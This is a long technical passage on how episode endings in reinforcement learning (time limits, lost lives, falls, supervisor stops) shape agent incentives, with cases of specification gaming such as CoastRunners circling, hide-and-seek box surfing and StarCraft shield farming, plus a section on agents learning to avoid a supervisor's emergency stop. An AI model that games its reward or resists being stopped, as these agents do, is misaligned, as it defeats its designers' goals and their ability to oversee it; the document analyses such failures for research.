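The smallest of the puzzles has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. B is a trap without an exit, and every step there costs 1 point. With a limit of T = 5 steps, the return depends only on when the agent jumps:

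| Step of the jump | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

An agent with a clock can stay for four steps and then jump, for a return of +1. A deterministic agent without a clock must do the same thing every time it is in A, so it either jumps on the first step and ends with −3 or never jumps and ends with 0. Jumping at random doesn't help, since an early jump loses more than a last-step jump gains. Pardo and colleagues say that staying is the best an agent without a clock can do for any T above 1. This is true for T above 2, but at T = 2 an agent that jumps from A with probability 0.5 at each step earns 0.25 on average.

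### Two goals and three steps

In the Two-Goal Gridworld, the agent earns 50 points for reaching the top right corner and 20 for reaching the bottom left corner. It starts in a random cell and loses 1 point for each move, but none for staying put. The episode ends when the agent reaches a goal or after three steps. Pardo and colleagues used the simplest form of Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns for every action in every cell.

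The agent with a clock has a separate table for each time step. It heads for the nearest goal if it can get there in time and otherwise stays where it is, which is the best policy when the time limit is three steps.

The agent without a clock heads for the nearest goal even when it has no chance of arriving. Its estimates for the cells next to the two goals are correct, at 49 and 19. But for all other cells, it mixes two kinds of target. One step in three hits the limit, so the estimate becomes

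v(s) = ⅔ · (−1 + γ · max v(s′)) + ⅓ · (−1)

where the maximum is over the neighbouring cells. With γ = 0.99, a cell two moves from the 50-point goal gets a value of about 31, a cell three moves away about 20 and a cell four moves away about 12. From four moves away, the agent can only spend its three steps and lose 3 points. The 12 points have leaked in from cells that the agent can reach only in other episodes, with other starting points.

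Algorithms that use the complete return instead of bootstrapping don't have this leak. They still can't solve the Last Moment problem without a clock, because the right choice in A depends on the time step.

With partial-episode bootstrapping, the agent heads for the 50-point goal from anywhere in the grid, which is the best policy without a time limit. Its episodes last at most three steps, but they start in random cells, so it can learn the whole route from short pieces. The three agents have the same grid and rewards, and they behave differently only because of how the learning program treats the third step.

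### Overtaking when time is short

In the third puzzle, Queue of Cars, the agent drives a car in a slow queue, nine slots from an exit, and earns 1 point for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of advancing the car one slot. Overtaking has an 80% chance of advancing it one slot and a 10% chance of causing a collision, which ends the episode. In the remaining 10% of cases, the car presumably stays where it is.

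When the agent is one slot from the exit with one step left, overtaking gives it an 80% chance of success, compared with 50% for queueing. With two steps left, it does better to queue first and overtake only if the queue does not move, which succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking immediately. From the starting position with unlimited time, an agent that never overtakes always reaches the exit, while one that always overtakes crashes about 65% of the time. If only nine steps are left, the agent has to advance on every step, and it succeeds 13% of the time by always overtaking and 0.2% by always queueing.

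Pardo and colleagues found that a PPO agent with a clock adapted its driving to the remaining time and the distance to the exit. Without a clock, PPO learned worse mixtures of safe and dangerous actions, which varied with the random seed.

No rule in this environment forbids collisions. An agent that crashes loses only its remaining chance of reaching the exit, which shrinks as time runs out. An agent five slots from the exit with three steps left has no chance, so crashing and queueing have the same return. Shortening the episode to save computation therefore makes dangerous driving more worthwhile. A cost budget for collisions would have to compensate for this, and the designer would have to recheck it whenever the time limit changed.

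### The hopper that dives

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for every step it stays up. The episode ends if its body drops below 0.7 metres. Pardo and colleagues trained it with a limit of 300 steps. The agent with a clock hopped along efficiently, then threw itself forward just before the limit to gain extra distance. The robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued. The agent without a clock did not learn this dive, and when trained without discounting, it sometimes learned to stand still and collect the bonus.

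The dive is a good strategy if the task is to get as far as possible in 300 steps, but it is useless if the designer wanted a robot that can hop indefinitely.

According to the preprint's introduction, a robot trained with partial-episode bootstrapping on episodes of only 200 steps hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time. (The description of the experiment gives the training limit as 300 steps.) The agent also clearly outperformed ordinary PPO, including a version trained with the usual limit of 1,000 steps. The comparison uses discounted returns, in which a reward at step 1,000 has only 0.004% of its original weight, so it doesn't indicate how many of the ten training runs produced a robot that could hop for two hours.

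The difference comes from whether the learning target includes the value of the last state. If it does, and the robot earns 1 point per step as in the earlier example, diving on the last step forfeits future rewards worth 99 points. If it doesn't, any extra distance makes the dive worthwhile.

In another test, a ball had to push a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, about enough for one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping reached far more targets than ordinary PPO. The designers made the surrounding walls stop the cube but let the ball through, so that the ball can get behind a cube stuck in a corner.

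### A rule for the last state

The diving hopper satisfies the safety property "the robot never falls within the episode" because it falls after step 300, when no labelling function is running. More test episodes would not reveal the problem, because each would also stop at step 300.

A stronger rule has two parts:

1. No state in the trace is unsafe.
2. If the time limit ended the episode, the last state allows a safe continuation, meaning that at least one sequence of K further actions avoids every unsafe state.

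The second part applies the test of the bounded-prescience shield once, at the end of the episode. It would rule out the winning move in the Last Moment problem. An agent that jumps on the fifth step receives no penalty within the episode, but it would lose a point on any possible sixth step. In Queue of Cars, the second part changes nothing, because a car that has not crashed can always stay in the queue. The danger there occurs within the episode, which the first part covers.

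The second part leaves out episodes that terminated, since nothing follows a terminal state. Towers and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a car race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the line terminates the episode, the car should take the last bend as fast as it can, even if it would crash just beyond the line, because the simulation ends before the crash. If crossing the line truncates the episode, the car has a reason to drive as though the race continued, which is slower but safer. For a car that will later race on a real track, the designer should therefore treat the finishing line as a truncation or apply the second part of the rule there as well.

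Checking the rule takes more work than labelling the trace. The simplest method is to keep running the same policy for K more steps, which adds K simulator steps per episode. If the robot stays up, the last state allowed a safe continuation. If it falls, some other sequence of actions might have saved it. The tester could hand control to a backup policy trained to recover, or search for a safe sequence directly. Hopper's motors accept any force within a range, so the tester can't try every sequence, and an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no safe one exists. In a random environment, the tester also has to repeat the continuation many times from the same state.

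A policy with a clock was never trained on negative remaining time, so the tester has to choose what the clock shows after the limit. The tester could reset it to 300, which would test whether the robot can recover from its final posture when it has an incentive to. Keeping the clock near zero would probably make the robot dive again.

### How far past the limit to look

The rule needs a value for K, and "forever" is not a length that a simulator can run. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, derive a limit for a related purpose. They wanted accurate value estimates before the main training began. To get them, they let a partly trained policy play and recorded its returns. If an episode stops at the usual limit T, the returns near the end leave out rewards that the policy would still have earned. They therefore let these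 episodes run longer, up to

T_ext = T + ln(τ(1 − γ) / r_max) / ln γ, rounded up

where r_max is the largest possible reward per step and τ is the error that they are willing to accept.

The formula follows from the sum of a geometric series. If the episode continues for n steps past the limit, the rewards after those n steps are worth at most r_max · γⁿ / (1 − γ), discounted back to the old limit. Setting this equal to τ and solving for n gives the number of extra steps. With a maximum reward of 1, γ = 0.99 and τ = 1, n is 458.2, which rounds up to 459 extra steps. The tolerance of 1 is 1% of the largest possible return, 100. Reducing the tolerance to 0.1 raises the number of extra steps to 688, and changing γ to 0.999 with τ = 1 raises it to 6,905.

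Across 15 simulated robot tasks, the longer episodes reduced the number of steps needed to reach a target score by 10.4%. The formula limits only the reward that an estimate leaves out, and Kernbach and colleagues did not design it for safety. A fall 500 steps after the time limit would hardly affect the estimate, no matter how badly it would damage a real robot.

Setting K to 459 steps would still expose the hopper's dive. By Pardo and colleagues' figures, a million steps take about two hours, so 459 steps take a little over three seconds. That is long enough for a fall, since an object dropped from one metre lands in less than half a second, but it could be much too short for a slower hazard, such as an overheating motor. A designer should choose K according to how long the hazard takes to develop, which the discount rate does not reflect. The extra steps also add a lot of simulation time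 to short episodes, 46% for an episode of 1,000 steps and 153% for one of 300.

### Endings in current software

Gymnasium's separate signals for termination and truncation make the correct target easy to write. The Farama Foundation's documentation shows the wrong version, which multiplies the next state's value by (1 − done), and the right one, which uses (1 − terminated). When the time limit is part of the task, the library has a wrapper that adds the time to the observations. The Foundation explains that the developers considered hiding the extra information inside the old "done" signal, but decided against it because old programs would have kept running with the error.

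The learning program needs the last state of an episode as well as the reason it ended, and parallel simulation can make that state harder to obtain. To save time, most researchers run many copies of an environment at once and reset each copy automatically when its episode ends. *Deep Dive* (Towers, 2025) explains that Gymnasium can reset a copy on the next step, reset it on the same step or leave the reset to the user. If the reset happens on the same step, the program receives the first observation of the new episode, and the last observation of the old one is in a separate field that a programmer can easily overlook. Code written for one of these modes doesn't work correctly with the others.

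Some simulators have discarded the last observation. Yann Berthelot's bug report, *BraxAutoResetWrapper discards terminal observation, breaking correct value bootstrapping on truncation*, describes this fault in MuJoCo Playground, a collection of simulated robot tasks from Google DeepMind, and in the related library Brax. At the time limit, a program that follows the usual formula adds the value of the starting state instead of the value of the state the robot was in. Berthelot considers this especially harmful for walking robots, which start upright. It also removes the incentive to end an episode safely, since a robot that is falling gets the same credit for future rewards as one that is standing firmly.

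dparikh79's *Preserve terminal observation in BraxAutoResetWrapper for truncation bootstrap* (2026) proposed a repair in May 2026. A maintainer called the report "a really good catch" but pointed out that saving the observation isn't sufficient, because the learning code also has to use it. To check for a safe continuation, a safety tester would also need the simulator's complete state at the time limit, from before the reset.

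Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, dealt with a similar problem in IsaacLab, which simulates thousands of robots in parallel and by default returns the state after the reset. They used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that stores its experience and learns from it repeatedly. They changed the software to store the last observation before the reset and to re-estimate its value each time the algorithm reuses it, since an estimate made at the time of recording would soon be out of date. Together with changes to how the robots explore and how rewards spread to earlier steps, this let the algorithm match PPO on seven robots with legs.

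Batches can also cause confusion, because the learning program collects its data in batches and one can end mid-episode. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast code for graphics processors, therefore treats the end of a batch as a third case alongside termination and truncation. Violating a safety rule can be another. In the experiments of *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a violation leaves the simulator running but multiplies the weight of all later rewards by exp(−λc), where c is the size of the violation and λ sets the severity. With λ = 1, a violation of size 1 reduces everything that follows to 37% of its value. The last state's value still counts at the time limit.

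Reports differ on how much the error matters in practice. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, found that counting the last state's value significantly improved a different algorithm, TD3, with the largest gains for two robots that regularly reach the time limit. They add that published work often fails to document this choice. In the GitHub discussion *PPO Implementation Ignores Time Limits*, a developer replied that correct handling does not usually make a significant difference to performance. But after a user in the forum thread *Migrating from StableBaselines3, not able to reproduce results* accidentally marked a step limit as a termination, the value estimates collapsed in two different libraries. These reports are compatible, because the damage depends on how often episodes reach the limit and how much reward lies beyond it.

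A small effect on the score also makes the error hard to find. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced up to 23 kinds of fault into the data passed between four simulated environments and a PPO program, including time limits reported as terminations. When a fault affected at most 10% of the values it could reach, checking whether the agent's return had improved enough detected the fault in no more than one run in ten. Of the 728 runs whose learning curves looked normal, 723 produced agents that scored about as well as agents trained without faults. Gou and Lu note that this may not hold for tasks with rare rewards or long episodes.

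Comparing the number, length and return of episodes on both sides also fails to reveal a time limit reported as a termination, since all three stay the same. Gou and Lu had each side record every step in a ledger, so that a program could compare the two records afterwards. This caught every fault of this kind in the three environments where they used it and added a median of 3% to the training time in one of them.

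In 12 of the Hopper runs, the fault changed only the observation at the moment of a fall. The learning program never uses that observation, because a fall has no future value, so training was identical to a run without the fault. But a labelling function that detects falls does use it, and could label the fall as safe if the fault replaces the observation with the previous step's, when the robot may still be above the threshold.

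## Play-time caps, lost lives and falls

Researchers who test agents on Atari games have long disagreed about when a run should end. Some stop the game after five minutes, some after thirty, and some end a training episode as soon as the player loses a life. These choices affect the scores researchers report and the risks agents learn to take.

### Five minutes, thirty minutes or no cap

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, measured how much the cap on play time affects agents' scores. They trained Rainbow and their own Rainbow-IQN, which combines Rainbow with IQN, and recorded each agent's scores after 5 minutes, after 30 minutes and with practically no limit. They scaled the scores so that 0% is a random player's score and 100% is the human world record, which exists for 58 of the games.

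| Play time | Rainbow: median score | Rainbow: games above the record | Rainbow-IQN: median score | Rainbow-IQN: games above the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 0 | 2.61% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 1 | 2.81% | 1 |
| No cap | 2.83% | 3 | 3.13% | 4 |

The median changes by only half a percentage point, presumably because the agents lose most games long before the cap. But the two algorithms' scores are also close, and Rainbow without a cap scores slightly higher than Rainbow-IQN at 30 minutes. Anyone who compared published scores with different caps could therefore rank the weaker algorithm first. The mistake was easy to make because most papers of the time used a 30-minute cap, while *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), which recommended how to run Atari experiments, used 5 minutes.

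The cap matters most in games that a good agent can play forever. In Atlantis, a trained agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed, and all good agents score nearly the same. The best published Atlantis score was 2,311,815 points, from the paper that introduced PPO. Toromanoff and colleagues think this score is almost certainly wrong, because it seems impossible to reach in 30 minutes. The human record is over 10 million, but people set such records over several hours of play.

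### The case for a cap

The cap dates from *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the software and included an option to end an episode after a fixed number of frames. Without it, a few games might never end. In Tennis, random play loses by about 24 points, so agents learn to keep the score at zero by not serving. The environment doesn't require a player to serve, although any human would assume that players must.

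Toromanoff and colleagues would still abolish the cap. They argue that agents learn to do nothing in Tennis with or without it, and that the cap distorts the results of all the other games. But when they removed it, they found an emulator bug. BattleZone, a tank game, regularly got stuck in a state where the player could neither score nor lose, and even 20 hours of random actions did not end the game. One such episode can ruin an entire training run. They therefore proposed ending an episode after five minutes without any reward, or after 100 hours in any case.

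This rule stops an agent that never serves, but not one that has found an endless supply of small rewards. In Bank Heist, their agent collected the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out, and they saw similar loops in Kangaroo and three other games. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) calls the proposal to drop the cap unreasonable because an agent in Kangaroo can go round in circles forever. The review also defends a 30-minute cap on the grounds that it forces agents to score quickly. That makes speed part of the task, so the agent should be able to observe the remaining time, as Pardo and colleagues argued.

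Without a play-time cap, some scores have no upper bound. Rainbow-IQN was still scoring in Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids after 100 hours, so Toromanoff and colleagues counted each of these games as 200% of the world record. Together, the three games contribute about 10 of the 31 percentage points in Rainbow-IQN's mean score.

Researchers still use different limits. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) stops games at 30 minutes. *ANO* (2026), which proposes a new learning algorithm, caps Atlantis at 27,000 steps, also 30 minutes. *AtariBench* (2026), a test for models that process both images and text, allows only 30 seconds and restarts the game immediately if it ends sooner. Its developers gave up playing until the game was over because the scores depended too much on how the prompt affected a model's risk-taking. As a check, they added a sentence to the prompt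 for the shooting game Phoenix, warning the model that it would lose a life if the bombs hit it. Because the game restarts immediately, a model that dies loses little more than its progress in the current game, so a high score is weak evidence of careful play.

### When crashing pays

An early ending changes an agent's return by cutting off the rewards that would have followed. Suppose a robot pays a cost of c per step and has n steps left, but no chance of reaching its goal. A crash ends the episode with a penalty of P. Without discounting, the two possible returns are

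carry on: −c · n
crash now: −P

so crashing is better whenever P is less than c · n. With a cost of 1 per step, 200 steps left and a crash penalty of 50, carrying on gives −200 and crashing gives −50. The designer meant the penalty as a deterrent, but the robot gains 150 points by crashing. The break-even point is 50 steps.

Discounting reduces the total step penalty over n steps to c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the total for 200 steps is about 87, which is still more than the crash penalty. The total stays below 100 however long the episode lasts, so a crash penalty of 100 would be enough. Without discounting, a designer who raises the time limit also has to raise the crash penalty.

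A robot can be in this position even when it is able to reach the goal. At the start of training, it has not yet found the goal, so every step seems to gain it nothing, and it may learn to crash before it discovers the reward for reaching the goal.

The sign reverses if the robot earns 1 point per step. Continuing for 200 more steps would now earn it 200 points, so it loses 250 points by crashing, and the designer wrote down only 50 of them. The other 200 shrink towards zero as the time limit approaches, which is why the hopper could dive at the end of its episode and lose little.

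A designer can't safely add a constant to the reward when a policy can end the episode early, because the constant can determine whether the agent stays alive or crashes. If every episode lasts exactly T steps, adding k to each step's reward adds k · T to the return of every policy, so their ranking doesn't change.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) points out that an agent trained only on an artificial reward of +1 for every step alive and 0 for dying can get a high score in Breakout, because keeping the ball in play also scores points. With negative rewards, an agent tries to end the episode as quickly as possible.

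Reda and colleagues varied the bonus for staying upright on a simulated two-legged walker. Without a bonus, the walker learned to fall forward. With a bonus of 5 per step, it balanced and never took a step. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best results when the test score excluded the bonus. A fall ended the episode in all three versions, so a specification that listed only this rule would not have distinguished them.

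### Ending at the first lost life

Most Atari games give the player several lives, and losing one does not usually reduce the score. In 2015, DQN's developers ended each training episode at the first lost life, although test episodes lasted for the whole game. They did not need to add a penalty, because almost all Atari rewards are positive and an agent whose episode has ended can earn nothing more. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) describes ending the episode this way as telling the agent to avoid losing a life at all costs. The paper compared training with and without these endings in Breakout and Seaquest. It found that the endings made early training faster and more stable, and significantly improved overall performance in more complex games. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) notes that the endings make an agent averse to risk.

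The hidden penalty is larger than the real loss from a death, unless the player is on their last life. Take a player with three lives who expects to score 100 points with each. After the first death, 200 points are still to come, but the learning program sets their value to zero. The agent therefore cannot learn when a life is worth sacrificing for a larger gain. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for this kind of research, leaves the setting off by default. Its developers found that the setting helps in some of the simpler games, but they cite earlier work in which it hindered agents in other games because the agents could not learn the true consequences of losing a life.

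*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* recommends ending episodes only when the game is over, partly to keep knowledge of particular games out of a test of general learning ability. When Toromanoff and colleagues re-evaluated Rainbow under these recommendations, its median score fell from 4.20% of the world record to 2.61%. They also turned on sticky actions and gave the agent all 18 joystick actions, so the change in when episodes end explains at most part of the drop. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) tested the life signal separately, in a version where play continues after a lost life but the learning program records a termination. It concluded that results with and without this setting are not comparable. In 2026, *ANO* still treated a lost life as the end of an episode during training, but recorded scores over complete games.

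In many games, the player has to press a particular button to continue after a death. Toromanoff and colleagues found that agents can get stuck for a long time because they don't press it.

The setting also affects how to interpret safety tests. Many of the 43 Atari properties forbid losing a life, and an agent whose training episodes ended at the first lost life has in effect trained on that rule. If it passes, it may not have learned to avoid losing lives from the score alone.

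### A humanoid on its hips

For most simulated walking robots, like the hopper, the episode ends if the torso drops below a minimum height. Dharna and colleagues give two reasons for this rule. It saves computing time, because a robot that has fallen over rarely makes further progress. It also makes learning easier. Without the rule, a robot might walk perfectly for ten seconds and then thrash on the ground, wasting energy and collecting penalties. The learning program scores each action by the rewards that follow it, so the thrashing would lower the scores of the good steps.

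In 2024, Batra and colleagues removed the rule from a humanoid robot to see what else it could do. Their algorithm looks for as many different ways of moving as possible and classifies them by the proportion of time each foot spends on the ground, from 0 for never to 1 for always. They assumed that 0 for both feet was impossible, since a walking robot has to touch the ground with something. But the robot immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air and keeping both feet off the ground almost all the time.

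The minimum height therefore had a third effect, which was to make the robot walk on its feet. Neither the reward for moving forward nor the measure of foot contact required this. A designer who removes the rule to give the robot more freedom, or to avoid the hidden penalty for falling, would have to replace it with a safety property such as "the torso must stay above this height". The episode would then continue after a fall, so the designer would also have to decide whether a robot that lies on the ground for 500 steps has violated the property once or 500 times.

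Whether sliding counts as a failure depends on the purpose. Batra and colleagues wanted a wide range of movements, and the robot found one they had thought impossible. Sliding would be less desirable in a robot that has to carry a tray.

### Stopped by a supervisor

A person supervising a robot may have an emergency stop to end the run when something goes wrong. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies how an agent can learn from such stops. The agent starts with an existing policy, such as one that imitates demonstrations, and receives −1 for each stop and 0 otherwise. In the experiments, a well-trained program replaces the human supervisor.

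An agent can avoid being stopped without doing its task. In one experiment, the supervisor stopped a simulated lunar lander when it came down too fast near the ground. An agent trained with an earlier method, which only tries to avoid stops, learned to stay away from the ground altogether. Pronovost and colleagues added a term that keeps the agent close to its original policy, which contains some information about how to land, and their agent landed successfully.

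They then set the reward for a stop to zero but recorded each stop as a termination. The agent had nothing new to learn and should have kept its original policy, but it learned to avoid stops and its success rate collapsed. Pronovost and colleagues explain that an agent can't collect any other rewards once the episode has ended, and this loss outweighs everything else. By the break-even calculation, the effect depends on those rewards being positive overall, so an agent that expected to lose points would have a reason to get itself stopped.

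Pronovost and colleagues therefore treat a stop as a truncation, like a time limit, so the learning target still includes the value of the state in which the supervisor stopped the robot. Suppose that this value is 20, γ is 0.99 and a stop carries a penalty of 1. Without a stop, the target is 19.8. A stop lowers the target by 1, to 18.8, if it is treated as a truncation, and by almost 21, to −1, if it is treated as a termination. Their theoretical argument is that a supervisor's stop does not change how the lander flies, whereas a termination adds a new dead end to the decision process, which their proofs assume stays the same.

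Truncation has a weakness here that it doesn't have with ordinary time limits. A time limit interrupts the robot in many different states, and the robot also passes through many of these in the middle of other episodes. A reliable supervisor always stops the robot in the same dangerous states, so the agent rarely experiences what comes next and has to estimate the value of these states from others. If the estimate is too high, the −1 may not be enough to keep the agent away.

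However, if a stop is treated as a termination, the agent loses all the further reward it expected. This gives it a strong incentive to prevent the stop if it can influence its supervisor, as in the gridworld with the off switch. Truncation leaves only the explicit penalty, which the designer can see and adjust.

Unnecessary stops also do more harm than missed ones, because each stop hides the rest of the episode. When the supervisor missed 99% of the stops it should have made, the lander still succeeded 95% of the time. When false stops interrupted about 99% of episodes that would otherwise have gone well, its success rate fell to 61%.

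### Endings when people supply the reward

Endings can also reveal the task to an agent that is supposed to learn it from people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents that had no access to the usual reward. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one in each pair. A neural network learned to predict a reward from these choices, and the agent learned to maximise it.

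Christiano and colleagues noticed that an agent can learn something about the task from an episode that ends when the robot falls over. To make sure the agent learned only from people, they stopped using episodes of variable length. In the robot tasks, they replaced the ending with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about from human feedback. In the Atari games, they kept resetting the game but no longer told the agent about lost lives or the end of an episode, so it experienced a single continuous game.

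There is a further reason to do this, which follows from how they fitted the reward. If S₁ and S₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards over two clips, the network's predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂))

Adding a constant to the reward for every step raises both sums by the same amount, since the clips are equally long, and leaves the probability unchanged. People's choices therefore can't determine whether an average step is worth +1 or −1. Christiano and colleagues set the average to zero. This is harmless when episodes have a fixed length, but if the agent could end an episode by falling over, the average they set could determine whether falling was worthwhile.

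Removing the endings also allowed new behaviour. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, to teach the hopper to do backflips and land upright each time. The usual rule for ending an episode would probably have cut off every attempt in mid-air.

In imitation learning, the reward comes from demonstrations. One common method trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. Its output D is the estimated probability that an action came from the expert, and the agent earns more reward the better it fools the discriminator. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that the formula for this reward contains a hidden assumption about endings:

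- With −log(1 − D), every reward is positive, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode.
- With log D, every reward is negative, so the agent gains by ending it.

To show how strong this effect is, they replaced the discriminator with one that always outputs 0.5. The hopper received the same positive reward for every step and no information about the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, since staying upright is a large part of the task. A good result in this environment is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned anything from the demonstrations.

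The same formula fails when the task is to finish quickly. In a small example, an expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. With γ = 0.99 and the discriminator outputs that Kostrikov and colleagues give, an agent that returns to state 1 once before finishing earns about 37% more reward than the expert. On a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible, an agent with this reward failed completely, despite 600 demonstrations.

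A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can give positive or negative rewards, but it doesn't solve the problem. At the start of training, the discriminator easily tells the agent's clumsy actions from the expert's, so most rewards are negative. Like the robot that crashes before finding its goal, the agent then often learns to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

Kostrikov and colleagues' solution is to give the ending a reward of its own. They treat the end of an episode as an extra state, which the agent enters and never leaves, and let the discriminator learn a reward r_end for it. The return from the last action is then

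r_last + γ · r_end / (1 − γ)

where most software implicitly sets r_end to zero. With γ = 0.99, even a reward of 0.1 per step in the extra state is worth 9.9 points at the moment the episode ends. If the expert's episodes end at the goal, the discriminator can learn that ending there is good, and if the expert never falls, it can learn that ending with a fall is bad. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned its tasks from imperfect human demonstrations. The algorithm adds the extra state only to episodes that terminated, so anyone who records demonstrations for it also has to record why each one ended.

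## Hide-and-seek, StarCraft and SafeLife

When designers removed the minimum height for the humanoid robot, it slid along on its hips, which showed them that the rule had been preventing this. In other environments, designers never wrote such a rule because they assumed any sensible player would follow it without being told.

Whether a failure counts as a missing constraint or a bad reward often depends on how the designers fixed it. Dharna and colleagues list one StarCraft exploit as a fault in the environment because the designers changed the simulator. If the designers had added a penalty instead, Dharna and colleagues would have listed it as a fault in the reward. A designer therefore can't use the category to choose a repair.

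### Circling in a lagoon

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game in which most people try to finish ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play for this score and found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

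The researchers had included the game in an internal benchmark on the assumption that its score reflected the goal of finishing the race. A benchmark that recorded only the score would have ranked this agent above human players.

Rewarding the boat for finishing would fix the reward. But even this standard example of a bad reward could be fixed by changing the environment instead. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the course had had no lagoon or a slightly different layout of targets.

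OpenAI suggested broader remedies, including human demonstrations and human feedback on the agent's play. Feedback can also fail. In a later experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, people watched a robotic claw and judged whether it had grasped an object. The agent learned to hold the claw in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers added visual cues to help people judge depth.

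### Hiders who ran away

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with movable boxes and ramps, which agents can grab and lock in place. The hiders earn 1 point per step if no seeker can see any of them and lose 1 point otherwise, and the seekers receive the opposite. For the first 96 of an episode's 240 steps, nobody earns points and the seekers cannot move, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

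This reward describes the game well, but early versions of the environment had no edge. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, so they always won. But the technology site Packt Hub reports that hiders learned to run endlessly with a box only "in rare cases". The missing constraint was that players must stay in the play area, a rule that children seldom need to be told.

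The problem did not show up in the score, because a hider who has run away earns as much as one who has hidden well. Baker and colleagues consider reward an insufficient measure of progress in games between agents, so they also tracked how far the boxes moved. They point out that this figure does not include direction. Somebody has to watch the game to tell whether a box is moving out of the arena or toward a fort.

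The designers built walls around the area and gave agents a reward of −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. If this penalty applies at every step, it easily outweighs the difference of 2 points per step between a hidden team and a visible one, but if it applied only once, a team that ran away would gain more than it lost by staying hidden for more than five steps.

The walls seem to have mattered a great deal. With one player on each team and a random set of boxes, agents in the standard environment developed six successive strategies. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls, the agents developed only two, and the hiders again ran away using boxes as movable shields. (With teams of varying size, four strategies still appeared without walls.)

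### Surfing boxes and vanishing ramps

In the repaired environment, the hiders learned to build forts after about 25 million episodes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders began dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there 10 million episodes later. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last strategy.

After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers started to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the hiders' fort. Agents in this simulator can move themselves whether or not they are touching the ground, and an agent that grabs the box beneath it moves the box too. The designers had left out the constraint that a person standing on a box cannot drag it along. Quanta Magazine reported that the researchers did not expect the trick.

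The researchers left box surfing in the game, and the hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building their fort. The hiders' reward continued to fall, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock everything. Baker and colleagues count box surfing among the six strategies that make their experiment interesting, but they also list it among the unwanted behaviours that future environments should prevent.

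Hiders also learned to exploit the simulator by pushing a ramp into a corner at an angle that let it pass through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. The −10 penalty applied to agents that left the area, but not to ramps. In a simpler version of the game, with a fixed room in one corner, agents also lost points for taking an object outside the area, which covers this exploit.

In another variant, the seekers collect food and the hiders try to stop them. Baker and colleagues hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food. To keep the hiders near the food, they took away 1 point when a hider came too close to the outer wall after the preparation phase. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the seekers into a corner and shut them in with boxes, because the designers had prevented the seekers from moving during that phase but let the hiders push them.

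Changing the penalty did not get rid of this strategy, because the penalty affected where the hiders stood, which was not the problem. Without any penalty, the strategy appeared after half as much training. With a penalty throughout the episode, it took twice as much training, and the hiders learned to stay near the centre and push the seekers away with a long box.

### StarCraft teams that gave up control

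*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents 14 small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit in one army and sees only the unit's surroundings, while the game's built-in program controls the other army. The standard reward gives points for damage, 10 more for each enemy killed and 200 for winning. A simpler option gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Reaching the time limit counts as a defeat, so, unlike in hide-and-seek, agents cannot win by running away.

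The standard reward had the same weakness as the score in CoastRunners. Some units have shields that recover if nobody attacks them for a while. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to leave these units alive, wait for their shields to recover and shoot at them again. If a shield absorbs 50 points of damage, four rounds earn as much as the bonus for winning, and a team that defeats the enemy before the time limit can collect both. The designers patched this exploit.

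*Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the benchmark with bonuses of 10 and 200, and defines the damage term as a change in the enemies' "health". Whether "health" includes shields determines whether agents can earn more reward by waiting.

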